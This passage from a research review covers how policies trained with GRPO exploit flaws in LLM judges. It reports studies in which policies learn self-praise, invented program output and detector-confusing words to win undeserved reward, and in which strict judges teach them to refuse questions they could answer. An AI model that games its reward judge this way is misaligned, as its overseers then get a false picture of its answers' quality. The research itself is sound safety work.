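GRPO rewards an accepted answer more strongly when the judge rejects the others in its group. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, the group mean is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.354, so the accepted answer has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.5. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of only about 0.5. In the experiments, the most exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems at the start and nearly two thirds of the answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems.

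An exploit must also do better than an ordinary answer. If the judge accepts a pattern 63% of the time and ordinary answers 20% of the time, the pattern pays well. If it accepts 64% of ordinary answers, the pattern gains nothing on average, however often the policy produces it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin turned this into a second score:

share of answers with the pattern × (false accept rate − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

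where q is the share of all the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. This score raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly because it rated patterns on easy problems as less dangerous. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, which may account for part of the gap.

Developers need to train on hard prompts, because a policy has little left to learn from those it already handles well. But the prompts that are hard for a frontier policy may also be the ones on which a panel makes the most mistakes.

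### From planted patterns to natural errors

All this evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and in the main runs the planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Most of the judges were small too. The largest judge used in training, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted stray symbols on 85% of problems but hardly any other pattern. Another recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems, so the researchers did not train against it. Size isn't the only thing that matters, since a judge with half a billion parameters, trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4%.

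Current frontier judges would probably reject nearly all of these patterns. They are more likely to over-reward features of real answers, such as length or a confident tone. A policy already produces these features often, so researchers would not need to plant them, but nobody has tested whether exposure predicts their spread.

Natural errors may also lack a common pattern. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks whose few original tests let some wrong programs pass. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted how many passed these tests but failed a much larger set. This count predicted well which tasks would later give undeserved rewards (rank correlation 0.80). But wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common over 400 training steps. On new tasks, the model's score differed by only 0.2 percentage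 points from that of a model trained with the larger set of tests, and the study could rule out a gap above 0.75 points.

A likely reason is that each weak test accepted a different wrong program, so the policy could not learn one trick that worked everywhere. A single planted string, however, could fool a judge on hundreds of problems. A panel's shared bias toward confident answers would be closer to the planted string, because confidence could earn extra reward on almost any prompt.

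### What this implies for a panel

None of these experiments tested the product rule on a panel, so what follows is an inference. If a panel accepts an answer by majority vote, the relevant false accept rate is the majority's. For a pattern in 1.2% of 256 answers, three judges would give these exposures:

| How often each judge accepts the pattern | Majority accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 63%, 2% and 2%, independently | 2.5% | 0.08 |
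| 63%, 63% and 2%, independently | 41% | 1.2 |
| 63% each, independently | 69% | 2.1 |
| 63% each, always on the same problems | 63% | 1.9 |

A majority vote among three judges almost eliminates a flaw that only one of them has. If all three have it, the vote doesn't help. If they also err independently and are each wrong more than half the time, the majority is wrong slightly more often than a single judge, as Condorcet's theorem implies. The policy would then probably exploit the most exposed flaw that at least two judges share. An audit of a panel should measure how often the majority accepts each pattern, because the judges' separate rates don't show whether they err on the same answers.

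A panel can also make a flaw earn reward less reliably without removing it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such flaws using a checker of arithmetic answers that was perfect except that it accepted wrong answers containing a certain word. When the word was the name of a programming language, the policies learned to write imitation programs with invented output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. When the flaw worked only 80% of the time, the policies learned much more slowly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, they no longer exploited the flaw and learned almost normally.

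By contrast, Lyu, Zhao and Qin's policies exploited patterns that the judge accepted about 60% of the time. The difference probably depends on how often an honest attempt could be rewarded. Egashira and colleagues' policies could learn to solve about 90% of the problems, so a trick that worked half the time was a poor alternative. On the hard problems in Lyu, Zhao and Qin's study, the judges accepted only about one ordinary answer in five. If this explanation is right, a panel that makes exploits less reliable protects best on tasks the policy can learn to do well.

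### Flaws that go along with good answers

Exposure is a weak predictor of how much harm an exploit will do. Egashira and colleagues found that the harm depends largely on whether the rewarded feature tends to occur in right or wrong answers. They measured this by averaging the advantages that a perfect checker would have given to answers with the feature. A positive average means that these answers are, on average, better than the others in their groups.

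They then trained 51 policies, each with a checker that always accepted one particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the main outcomes:

| Phrase's share of answers at the start | Average true advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases appear in sound step-by-step solutions. The policies learned to use them and still solved many problems, but stopped improving once the checker accepted nearly everything. The common phrase with a negative value came from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt without giving an answer. The rarer phrase with a negative value disappeared because, at first, the policy gained more from solving problems than from the occasional unearned reward.

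The overall error rate did not reflect these differences. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right number. Limiting these to answers that were too high, or to answers that were too low, lowered the initial error rate but led to worse policies. The main results also held for a policy with 32 billion parameters, though the task was still simple arithmetic.

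Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, carried out a similar experiment with open-ended answers. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge looked for a particular feature that had no bearing on the rubric. The reward was

rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

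The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers tested four features on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks, one feature per run. Because they knew the bonus, they could see when the total reward and the rubric score began to diverge. The policy hacked the reward in six of the eight runs. The other two runs tested well-wishing phrases in instruction tasks and a fixed structure in medical answers. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare for the policy to discover, which would fit the idea of exposure.

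The odds ratio measures how closely a feature goes with good answers. It is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one, calculated here over the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Well-wishing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
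| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

Without a bonus, training gave test scores of 47.4 on the medical task and 33.3 on the instruction task. Within each task, the policy discovered features sooner when they were more common in good answers. Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage, so a run that shows no problems after 300 steps may still fail badly later. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, and Wang and colleagues do not separate the effect of the odds ratio from that of how common each feature was at the start.

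Most features spread quickly once the policy discovered them. The exception was the fixed structure, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable policy might not have this difficulty.

The researchers also varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1, and features with lower odds ratios still took longer to discover. On a panel of three that averages its scores, one judge's undeserved bonus of 1 becomes 0.33, which is within the range they tested. Averaging may only delay the discovery of a flaw that a majority vote would block. But a real judge's bias may be less consistent than this bonus.

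A benchmark scored by a language model can also fail to reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers, the policy that learned to praise itself in instruction tasks scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also favors self-praising answers.

### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

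A developer who discovers that a judge favours long answers might subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, warn that the policy may then turn to another feature that the judge also overrates. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, not a language model judge. They ran it without a penalty and with two strengths of penalty, four times each:

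| Measure | No penalty | Moderate penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. The researchers attribute this to reward models tending to favour confident wording, and to a policy penalised for length dropping its hedges first. They found no significant change in sycophancy, measured as giving way when a user questions an answer.

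The harm is clearer than its cause. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and the researchers did not measure whether the reward model favoured confident answers more strongly during these runs. The strong penalty may have damaged the policy in a way that has little to do with confidence. The accuracy under that penalty is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

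They also prove, more generally, that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably determine whether a correction has removed a bias, shifted the policy toward another one, or gone too far and removed something useful. This holds even if the true reward of every answer in the set is known. The proof uses four cases in which the fixed answers and all their scores are identical and only the starting policy differs. Suppose a corrected reward still overrates confident wording. A starting policy that varies its tone a great deal will soon produce confident answers and be rewarded for them, while one that always writes in the same tone may not. The fixed answers are the same in both cases, so testing on them can't show which will happen. Exposure depends on the starting policy for much the same reason.

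Testing a judge on fixed answers can also mislead, particularly for GRPO. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. Across all prompts together, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newest models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so this new bias would affect the policy even though the correlation across all prompts is close to zero.

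The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections, and none had enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without strengthening another. They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against a correction, then testing the correction on those policies' answers and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. The same test would suit a panel whose judges have new instructions to ignore length, though it can only detect a shift toward features that the developer measures.

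## What a model carries from its judge to new questions

Tricks like self-praise can work on almost any prompt, but many of a judge's mistakes concern a single answer, such as a wrong date it accepts or an unusual but correct name it rejects. Users will mostly send prompts that were not in the training set, so a developer needs to know whether such mistakes affect those prompts too. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, examines this in 814 training runs.

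Yue and Vance trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run used GRPO with eight answers per question and a KL penalty. The policy trained on 750 questions from one of three public collections (PopQA, TriviaQA or NQ-open), seeing each question about five times in 120 steps. Yue and Vance then tested each trained policy on about 750 other questions from the same collection. They report the true reward on a scale from 0 to 100, with "I don't know" worth 50.

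Four open-weight judges with 9 to 13 billion parameters supplied most of the verdicts: Qwen3.5-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Gemma-4-12B and OLMo-2-13B. Their prompts did not include the correct answers. In other runs, the reward came from the answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5, or the Qwen judge with the correct answer in its prompt.

### Why strictness matters when a policy can decline to answer

GRPO normally cancels the effect of a judge's overall strictness, but not when one possible reply has a fixed reward. "I don't know" earns 0.5 however strict the judge is, so a stricter judge lowers the reward for answering relative to saying "I don't know".

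Suppose seven of the eight samples give the same answer and the eighth is "I don't know". If the judge accepts the answer, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38 and "I don't know" gets −2.65. If the judge rejects it, the signs reverse and the policy is pushed strongly toward declining. If all eight samples had given the rejected answer, each would have had an advantage of 0 and the policy would have learned nothing.

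In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, declining to answer earned no reward, which helps explain why false rejects did little lasting damage. When their checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one policy switched to Chinese and another inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both policies still learned the arithmetic, but later. Egashira and colleagues note that a checker that rejects everything in some domain can at worst stop progress there. If "I don't know" earned a reward, the same rejections would teach the policy to stop answering.

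There are still good reasons to reward "I don't know" more than a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) used rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which under GRPO are equivalent to any evenly spaced rewards in the same order. When "I don't know" earned the same reward as a wrong answer, the policy almost stopped saying it. *TIAR* (2026) shows that with these three rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If a judge supplies the reward, this threshold applies to the chance that the judge accepts the answer.

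Each of Yue and Vance's judges returned a probability that the answer was correct, and the researchers chose the threshold for acceptance. This table shows the Qwen judge with Llama as the policy on PopQA, whose questions here concern well-known people, places and works:

| Judge's threshold | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | "I don't know" on new questions | Wrong answers on new questions | True reward |
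|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% | 49% | 1% | 18% | 81.7 |
| 0.80 | 26% | 18% | 26% | 6% | 81.0 |
| 0.94 | 42% | 6% | 48% | 2% | 74.3 |
| 0.98 | 56% | 2% | 61% | 0.4% | 69.0 |

Llama scored 80.7 before training and 83.7 after training with the answer key. At the lowest threshold, the judge accepts so many wrong answers that the policy hardly learns to decline. At the highest threshold, the policy is almost never wrong but scores far below the untrained model. A threshold of 0.80 seems a sensible compromise, because the judge then accepts about as many answers as the answer key would.

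A strict judge has to reject many right answers, however well it can tell right answers from wrong ones, and its own preferences only determine which ones. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share A of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. About 83% of Llama's sampled answers were right, so a judge that accepts 35% of the sampled answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones.

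A higher reward for "I don't know" does not substitute for a stricter judge. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in a group that contains only accepted answers and "I don't know", rewarding "I don't know" with 0.85 gives exactly the same advantages as 0.5. Yue and Vance tried 0.85 without that division. With the lenient Qwen judge, the Qwen policy still declined only 17% of new questions, compared with 38% when the answer key supplied the reward, and it gave twice as many wrong answers as with the answer key.

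### Verdicts on single answers

When a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy mostly learned to give that answer only to that question. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

In a cleaner test, Yue and Vance used a program that accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35% of wrong question-and-answer pairs. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, which is what chance would give. The policies learned the accepted wrong answers through repeated training on the same questions. The first repeat had a clear effect, while 100 extra steps without more repeats per question had almost none. Training on fresh prompts should therefore prevent much of this memorisation.

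Policies also carried over little from correct verdicts to new questions. The researchers compared policies trained with well-informed judges to the untrained model following a simple rule. The untrained model answered each question 32 times, then declined the questions on which its answers agreed least, until it had declined as many as the trained policy. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on average. Those trained with Sonnet as the judge scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge saw the correct answers scored 1.0 above, but neither lead was statistically clear.

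*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* also tracked individual answers. Per hundred new questions, training with these three sources of reward turned 1.5 to 2.0 wrong answers into right ones and 1.1 to 1.5 right answers into wrong ones. Some answers change in this way even when the reward contains no outside knowledge. After subtracting those changes, the knowledge in the reward was worth between 0.4 and 1.2 answers per hundred.

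So the policies mainly learned to do in one attempt what the untrained model could already do in 32. This saves a good deal of computation but doesn't add new knowledge. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that two models' skill at declining is comparable only when both answer the same share of questions, and that models trained to decline differ from others in how they answer, not in how well they choose when to decline.

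The form of an answer carried over much better. In all eight runs where a checker accepted most wrong answers of at least five words, the trained models also gave long answers to new questions. The OLMo judge led Llama to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences, and about a third of the answers that had been wrong were then counted as right, although the check was sometimes too lenient. A smaller policy trained without a KL penalty gave the same invented sentence in reply to 590 of 718 new questions because its judge accepted it.

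The researchers put several kinds of error on one scale, dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

| What the judge or checker did | Share of the effect on new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejected right answers to a random half of the questions of every kind | 4% |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges rejected | 9% |
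| Rejected right answers according to a strict judge's own opinions | 17–27% |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejected most right answers to eight whole kinds of question | 77–87% |

An error carries over when the policy can recognise the pattern behind it, either in the question or in its own answer.

### Twelve answers about former states

Before training, Llama named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples. After training with the Qwen judge at a threshold of 0.98, it replied "I don't know" in all six runs. It also stopped giving the capitals of Yugoslavia, South Vietnam and Austria-Hungary, but still gave the capital of Kazakhstan.

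Yue and Vance tested this systematically with 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused (answered "I don't know") for 98% of those 187 and 1% of the present-day ones.

The cause was seventeen of the 750 training questions, which asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of these correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of the twelve answers. For example, the judge gave Rome a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the threshold was higher.

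All four judges had this effect on Llama when the researchers set their thresholds so that they accepted about 35% of its answers:

| Judge | Former capitals the judge accepts | Former capitals Llama refuses | Present-day capitals the judge accepts | Present-day capitals Llama refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13% | 98% | 86% | 1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 14% | 94% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 37% | 91% | 88% | 1% |
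| OLMo-2-13B | 16% | 89% | 54% | 5% |

The policy came close to treating all questions of one kind alike, even though the judge's verdicts on them were mixed. Gemma would have accepted more than a third of the former capitals, and OLMo would have rejected nearly half of the present-day ones. A policy that treats all questions of one kind alike earns the most reward by answering if the judge accepts more than half of its answers and declining otherwise, and the results in the table fit that pattern. This can't be the whole explanation, because at a threshold of 0.80 the Qwen judge accepted 70% of the former capitals, yet Llama still declined 42% of them on average, with single runs between 10% and 68%. A formula based on expected reward also failed to predict the differences between judges.

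Some of the loss comes from strictness alone. Policies trained with the answer key, but with right answers rejected at random until the policies declined equally often, refused 50% of the former capitals (Llama) and 19% (Qwen). The four judges' Qwen policies refused 53% to 82%. For Llama, which answers the judges reject explains only about half of the loss at the strictest setting. It explains nearly all of the loss at 0.80, where random rejections cause a loss of only 5%.

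To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from the strict Mistral judge, then changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers:

| Number of the twelve answers rejected | Former capitals refused by Llama | Former capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The researchers repeated the test with verdicts copied from the Qwen judge at 0.80. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when the list accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the two sets of results did not overlap. When the researchers instead rejected whole kinds of question that did not include capitals, the policies declined about two thirds of all new questions but at most 2% of those about former capitals. A category is therefore at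 risk of refusal when the judge rejects examples from that category.

Llama also refused 83% of the "In what country is X?" questions that it had previously answered confidently and correctly, compared with 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. This loss disappeared at the more lenient threshold of 0.80.

### Withheld answers and lost ones

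The policies could still name most of the capitals they had refused to give. When the researchers blocked "I don't know" and any refusal that replaced it during generation, the Llama policy trained with the strict Qwen judge gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. Across all four judges, the figure was 95% for Llama policies and 90% for Qwen policies.

Models sometimes lose knowledge during training. The answer key for NQ-open compares answers with short reference strings, and it marked 37% to 39% of correct answers wrong, across all kinds of question. In four of six Qwen runs trained with this key, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, these models got only 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

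Such a collapse is hard to reverse, because eight replies of "I don't know" all earn 0.5, which leaves no advantage to learn from. *KARL* (2026) describes the same problem with fixed rewards for right, wrong and declined answers, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a theory of it.

### Why a few shared errors outweigh many scattered ones

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation of why even 12 verdicts out of 750 could matter. Each prompt contributes a small change to the policy's weights, and a training step applies the sum. These changes add up in the same way as the errors of judges on a panel. If 256 prompts contribute changes of typical size s with no shared direction, the changes mostly cancel and their sum has size 16s. If their directions have an average correlation of just 0.02, the sum is about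 40s. As the batch grows, errors that follow a rule therefore grow about as fast as the useful signal, while unrelated errors become small relative to it.

Wilson and colleagues checked this on mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They reversed some of the answer key's verdicts and compared the direction of the resulting update with the direction of the correct update. In the table, 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and a negative number means the update points partly the wrong way. Estimates can be slightly above 1.

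| Share of verdicts reversed, approximately | Chosen at random | Longest right and shortest wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Yue and Vance did not measure updates in this way, but their results are consistent with Wilson and colleagues' account. The rejected capitals share a feature that the policy can detect from the question, so these rejections probably push it in one direction, while arbitrary false accepts have no such shared feature. Wilson and colleagues also expect errors to build up when a policy revisits the same prompts, which is how the wrong answers became fixed in Yue and Vance's runs.

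A policy can inherit its judge's doubts without seeing any question more than once, however. When Yue and Vance showed the policies 3,840 questions once each, instead of 750 questions about five times each, the judge's rejections carried over about as strongly. Fresh prompts protect against memorised answers, but they don't prevent lost categories.

### Why the usual measures miss the loss

Llama had known only 11 former capitals among the 750 ordinary PopQA test questions. If it no longer answered any of them correctly, its accuracy would fall by 1.5 percentage points, and a developer could easily overlook that drop or attribute it to caution.

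A strict judge also doesn't make a policy decline more known answers overall than random rejections do. At equal rates of "I don't know", policies trained with strict judges declined to give a known answer on 25.5 of every hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections. The strict judges shifted refusals toward the kinds of question where they rejected answers most often. In the test where refusals in the category rose from 5% to 90%, the policy that lost the category answered "I don't know" to 6% of all new questions, compared with 8% for the policy that kept it. The policy that lost the category had a true reward 2.6 points lower, but measuring that difference requires an answer key, which would make the judge unnecessary.

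*Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting results by category for a similar reason. It cites work in which policies trained on their own majority answers lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

A developer can also look for the problem before training. Yue and Vance suggest collecting the answers that the untrained model gives almost every time and counting how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. The strict judges rejected 75% of such answers about former states, compared with 39% to 46% overall. This check needs no answer key, but it works only if the questions are grouped into the right categories. Most capital questions in the training set concerned familiar countries, so the count for capitals as a whole looked reassuring. At the threshold of 0.80, the count also failed to predict which kinds of question Llama would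 refuse most.

### A panel with the same doubts

Yue and Vance then tested a majority vote of five judges, adding Granite-3.3-8B to the other four. They set the judges' thresholds so that the panel accepted 35% of the untrained policy's answers. They collected the verdicts once and used them as a fixed answer key.

The panel distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members. Its AUROC was 0.96 on Qwen's answers, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 for single judges, and 0.90 on Llama's, compared with 0.82 to 0.87. Yet it rejected the answers to eleven of the twelve training questions about former capitals for Qwen and ten for Llama. After training, Qwen refused 85% of the former-capital questions it had known the answers to, and Llama refused 95%, about as many as after training with the worst single judges.

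This happens because the judges tend to reject the same right answers. On PopQA, when one of the four main judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. If the judges were independent, that figure would have been roughly 45% for Qwen's answers and 60% for Llama's, because each judge rejected so many at these thresholds. The policy's uncertainty doesn't account for the overlap, since the judges also rejected 35% to 48% of the right answers that the policy had given 32 times out of 32.

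The test is somewhat unfair to panels because it holds strictness constant. Since a panel is more accurate, a developer could let it accept more answers without accepting more wrong ones. When Yue and Vance loosened the panel until it accepted as many wrong answers as a moderately strict single judge, it rejected only two of the twelve former capitals for Qwen and four for Llama, while the single judges rejected four to eight. They did not train policies with this looser panel. In the edited lists, four rejections were enough to make Llama lose most of the category, although those lists were also strict about everything else.

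All five judges were small. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the only judge, the policies never refused a capital they had known in any of six runs. Sonnet taught them when to decline without a stricter threshold, so this result doesn't show what would happen if it had to reject most right answers. Results with the Qwen judge suggest that knowing the correct answers may not be enough to prevent losses. With those answers in its prompt, Qwen caused no loss at its normal threshold, but its own rejections carried over to new questions once the researchers made it accept only 35% of answers.

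A panel of frontier models would probably be safe on questions its members can answer confidently, but it might not be on questions where they share doubts. Those are also the questions where a developer may be tempted to make the panel strict.

Nobody has shown that the same happens in open-ended writing. Yue and Vance had two judges score replies to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests. The judges' rejections of harmless replies were not concentrated in particular categories, so Yue and Vance did not train a policy. Many writing tasks also have no reply with a fixed reward. The closest parallel may be a rubric that deducts points for false statements. If a judge often mistakes true statements about some subject for false ones, a policy could avoid the deduction by leaving that subject out.

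### Rewarding the policy's own majority answer

If little of a judge's knowledge reaches new questions, a policy might do as well without a judge. Yue and Vance had each untrained policy answer every training question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, the shared answer became the key for that question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Creating the keys took 24,000 short answers, whereas a judge returns up to 30,720 verdicts in a run.

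The table shows true reward on new questions after training with this vote and after training with the real answer key. The last column shows how many of the 32 answers had to agree before the policy was right at least half the time.

| Policy and questions | Own vote | Answer key | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 71.2 | 71.4 | 13 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 65.9 | 69.3 | 29 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 57.7 | 55.1 | 23 |
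| Llama, PopQA | 82.9 | 83.7 | 8 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 80.5 | 81.0 | 16 |
| Llama, NQ-open | 60.9 | 59.8 | 14 |

On average, models trained with the vote scored 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. The average for Qwen on NQ-open leaves out the four answer-key runs that collapsed. Models trained with Sonnet as the judge scored 2.0 points higher than those trained with the vote. The policies refused to answer questions about 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known. Requiring all 32 answers to agree raised this to 24% and 59%, so a strict vote also makes the policies stop answering some questions in this category that they could answer before.

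The exception is Qwen on TriviaQA, where the policy was overconfident. When 20 to 25 of its answers agreed, they were right only 47% of the time, so the vote often rewarded mistakes and the policy learned to answer nearly everything. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but finding the right threshold takes some labelled questions. With 100 labelled questions, the estimated threshold still ranged from 15 to 31.

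Other studies recompute the vote from the current policy during training. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that this drives the policy toward whatever answer it preferred at the start, right or wrong. Their model uses the same idealised form of training as Aouad and colleagues. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the probability of the preferred answer rises from 40% to 64% after one full round and 83% after two. In their experiments on mathematics, accuracy at first kept up with training on the answer key, then fell while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

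*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar rise and fall when a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. Only a mathematics-specialised model trained on mathematics problems stayed stable. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in one study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

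Yue and Vance's vote may have avoided this because it never changed, because it rewarded "I don't know" where the policy was unsure, and because their runs were short. A fixed vote is probably less useful for teaching a policy to solve harder problems. In mathematics, Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but gave much less useful updates. Even with fresh votes, the majority answer was right on 77% of test problems after 20 steps, compared with 85% after training with the answer key.

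Voting also requires answers that a program can match with one another, which rules out most open-ended writing.

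## Training runs checked by stronger judges

Open-ended tasks such as medical advice have no answer key, so researchers can use a stronger reference judge to detect when a policy starts to hack its training judge. They train the policy against a cheaper judge and save copies of the policy at regular intervals. Each copy answers the same test prompts, and both judges score the answers. If both scores rise, the policy is probably improving, but if only the training judge's score rises, the policy is probably exploiting mistakes that the reference judge doesn't make.

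Gao and colleagues did something similar with their gold model, but they defined its scores as the truth. With real judges, the check works only if the reference judge is usually right when it disagrees with the training judge, and if answers that fool the training judge don't also fool the reference judge. Both conditions held reasonably well in a study by the data company Scale AI. In a study by Meta and Yale University, the policy learned to fool the reference judge too.

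### Scale AI's four training runs

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in one run and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in another. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on training, graded the same answers with the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge, so any difference in the scores came from the judges.

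The researchers measured hacking with an exploitation rate. It covers only the criteria that the training judge credits at one check but did not credit at the check before, 25 iterations earlier:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the training judge newly credits five criteria of equal weight and all three panel judges reject two of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel judge accepts it, so the researchers regard the rate as a lower bound.

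| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Even a modest error rate produces a lot of undeserved credit when a policy fails most criteria, which helps explain the starting rate of 39%. False accepts made up only 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts, but the untrained policy met only about 29% of the criteria. With false rejects at 6.8%, the judge would correctly approve about 22% of all criteria and wrongly approve about 10%, so nearly a third of its approvals would be wrong.

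Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the policy isn't hacking more. The policy writes a new answer at every check, so some criteria gain credit by chance. Once real improvement slows, these chance gains make up more of the new credit, which can raise the rate. The panel's own scores are therefore important additional evidence. The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a panel member, graded the answers.

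| Training step | Panel's score, GPT-4o-mini run | HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini run | HealthBench, GPT-OSS-120B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

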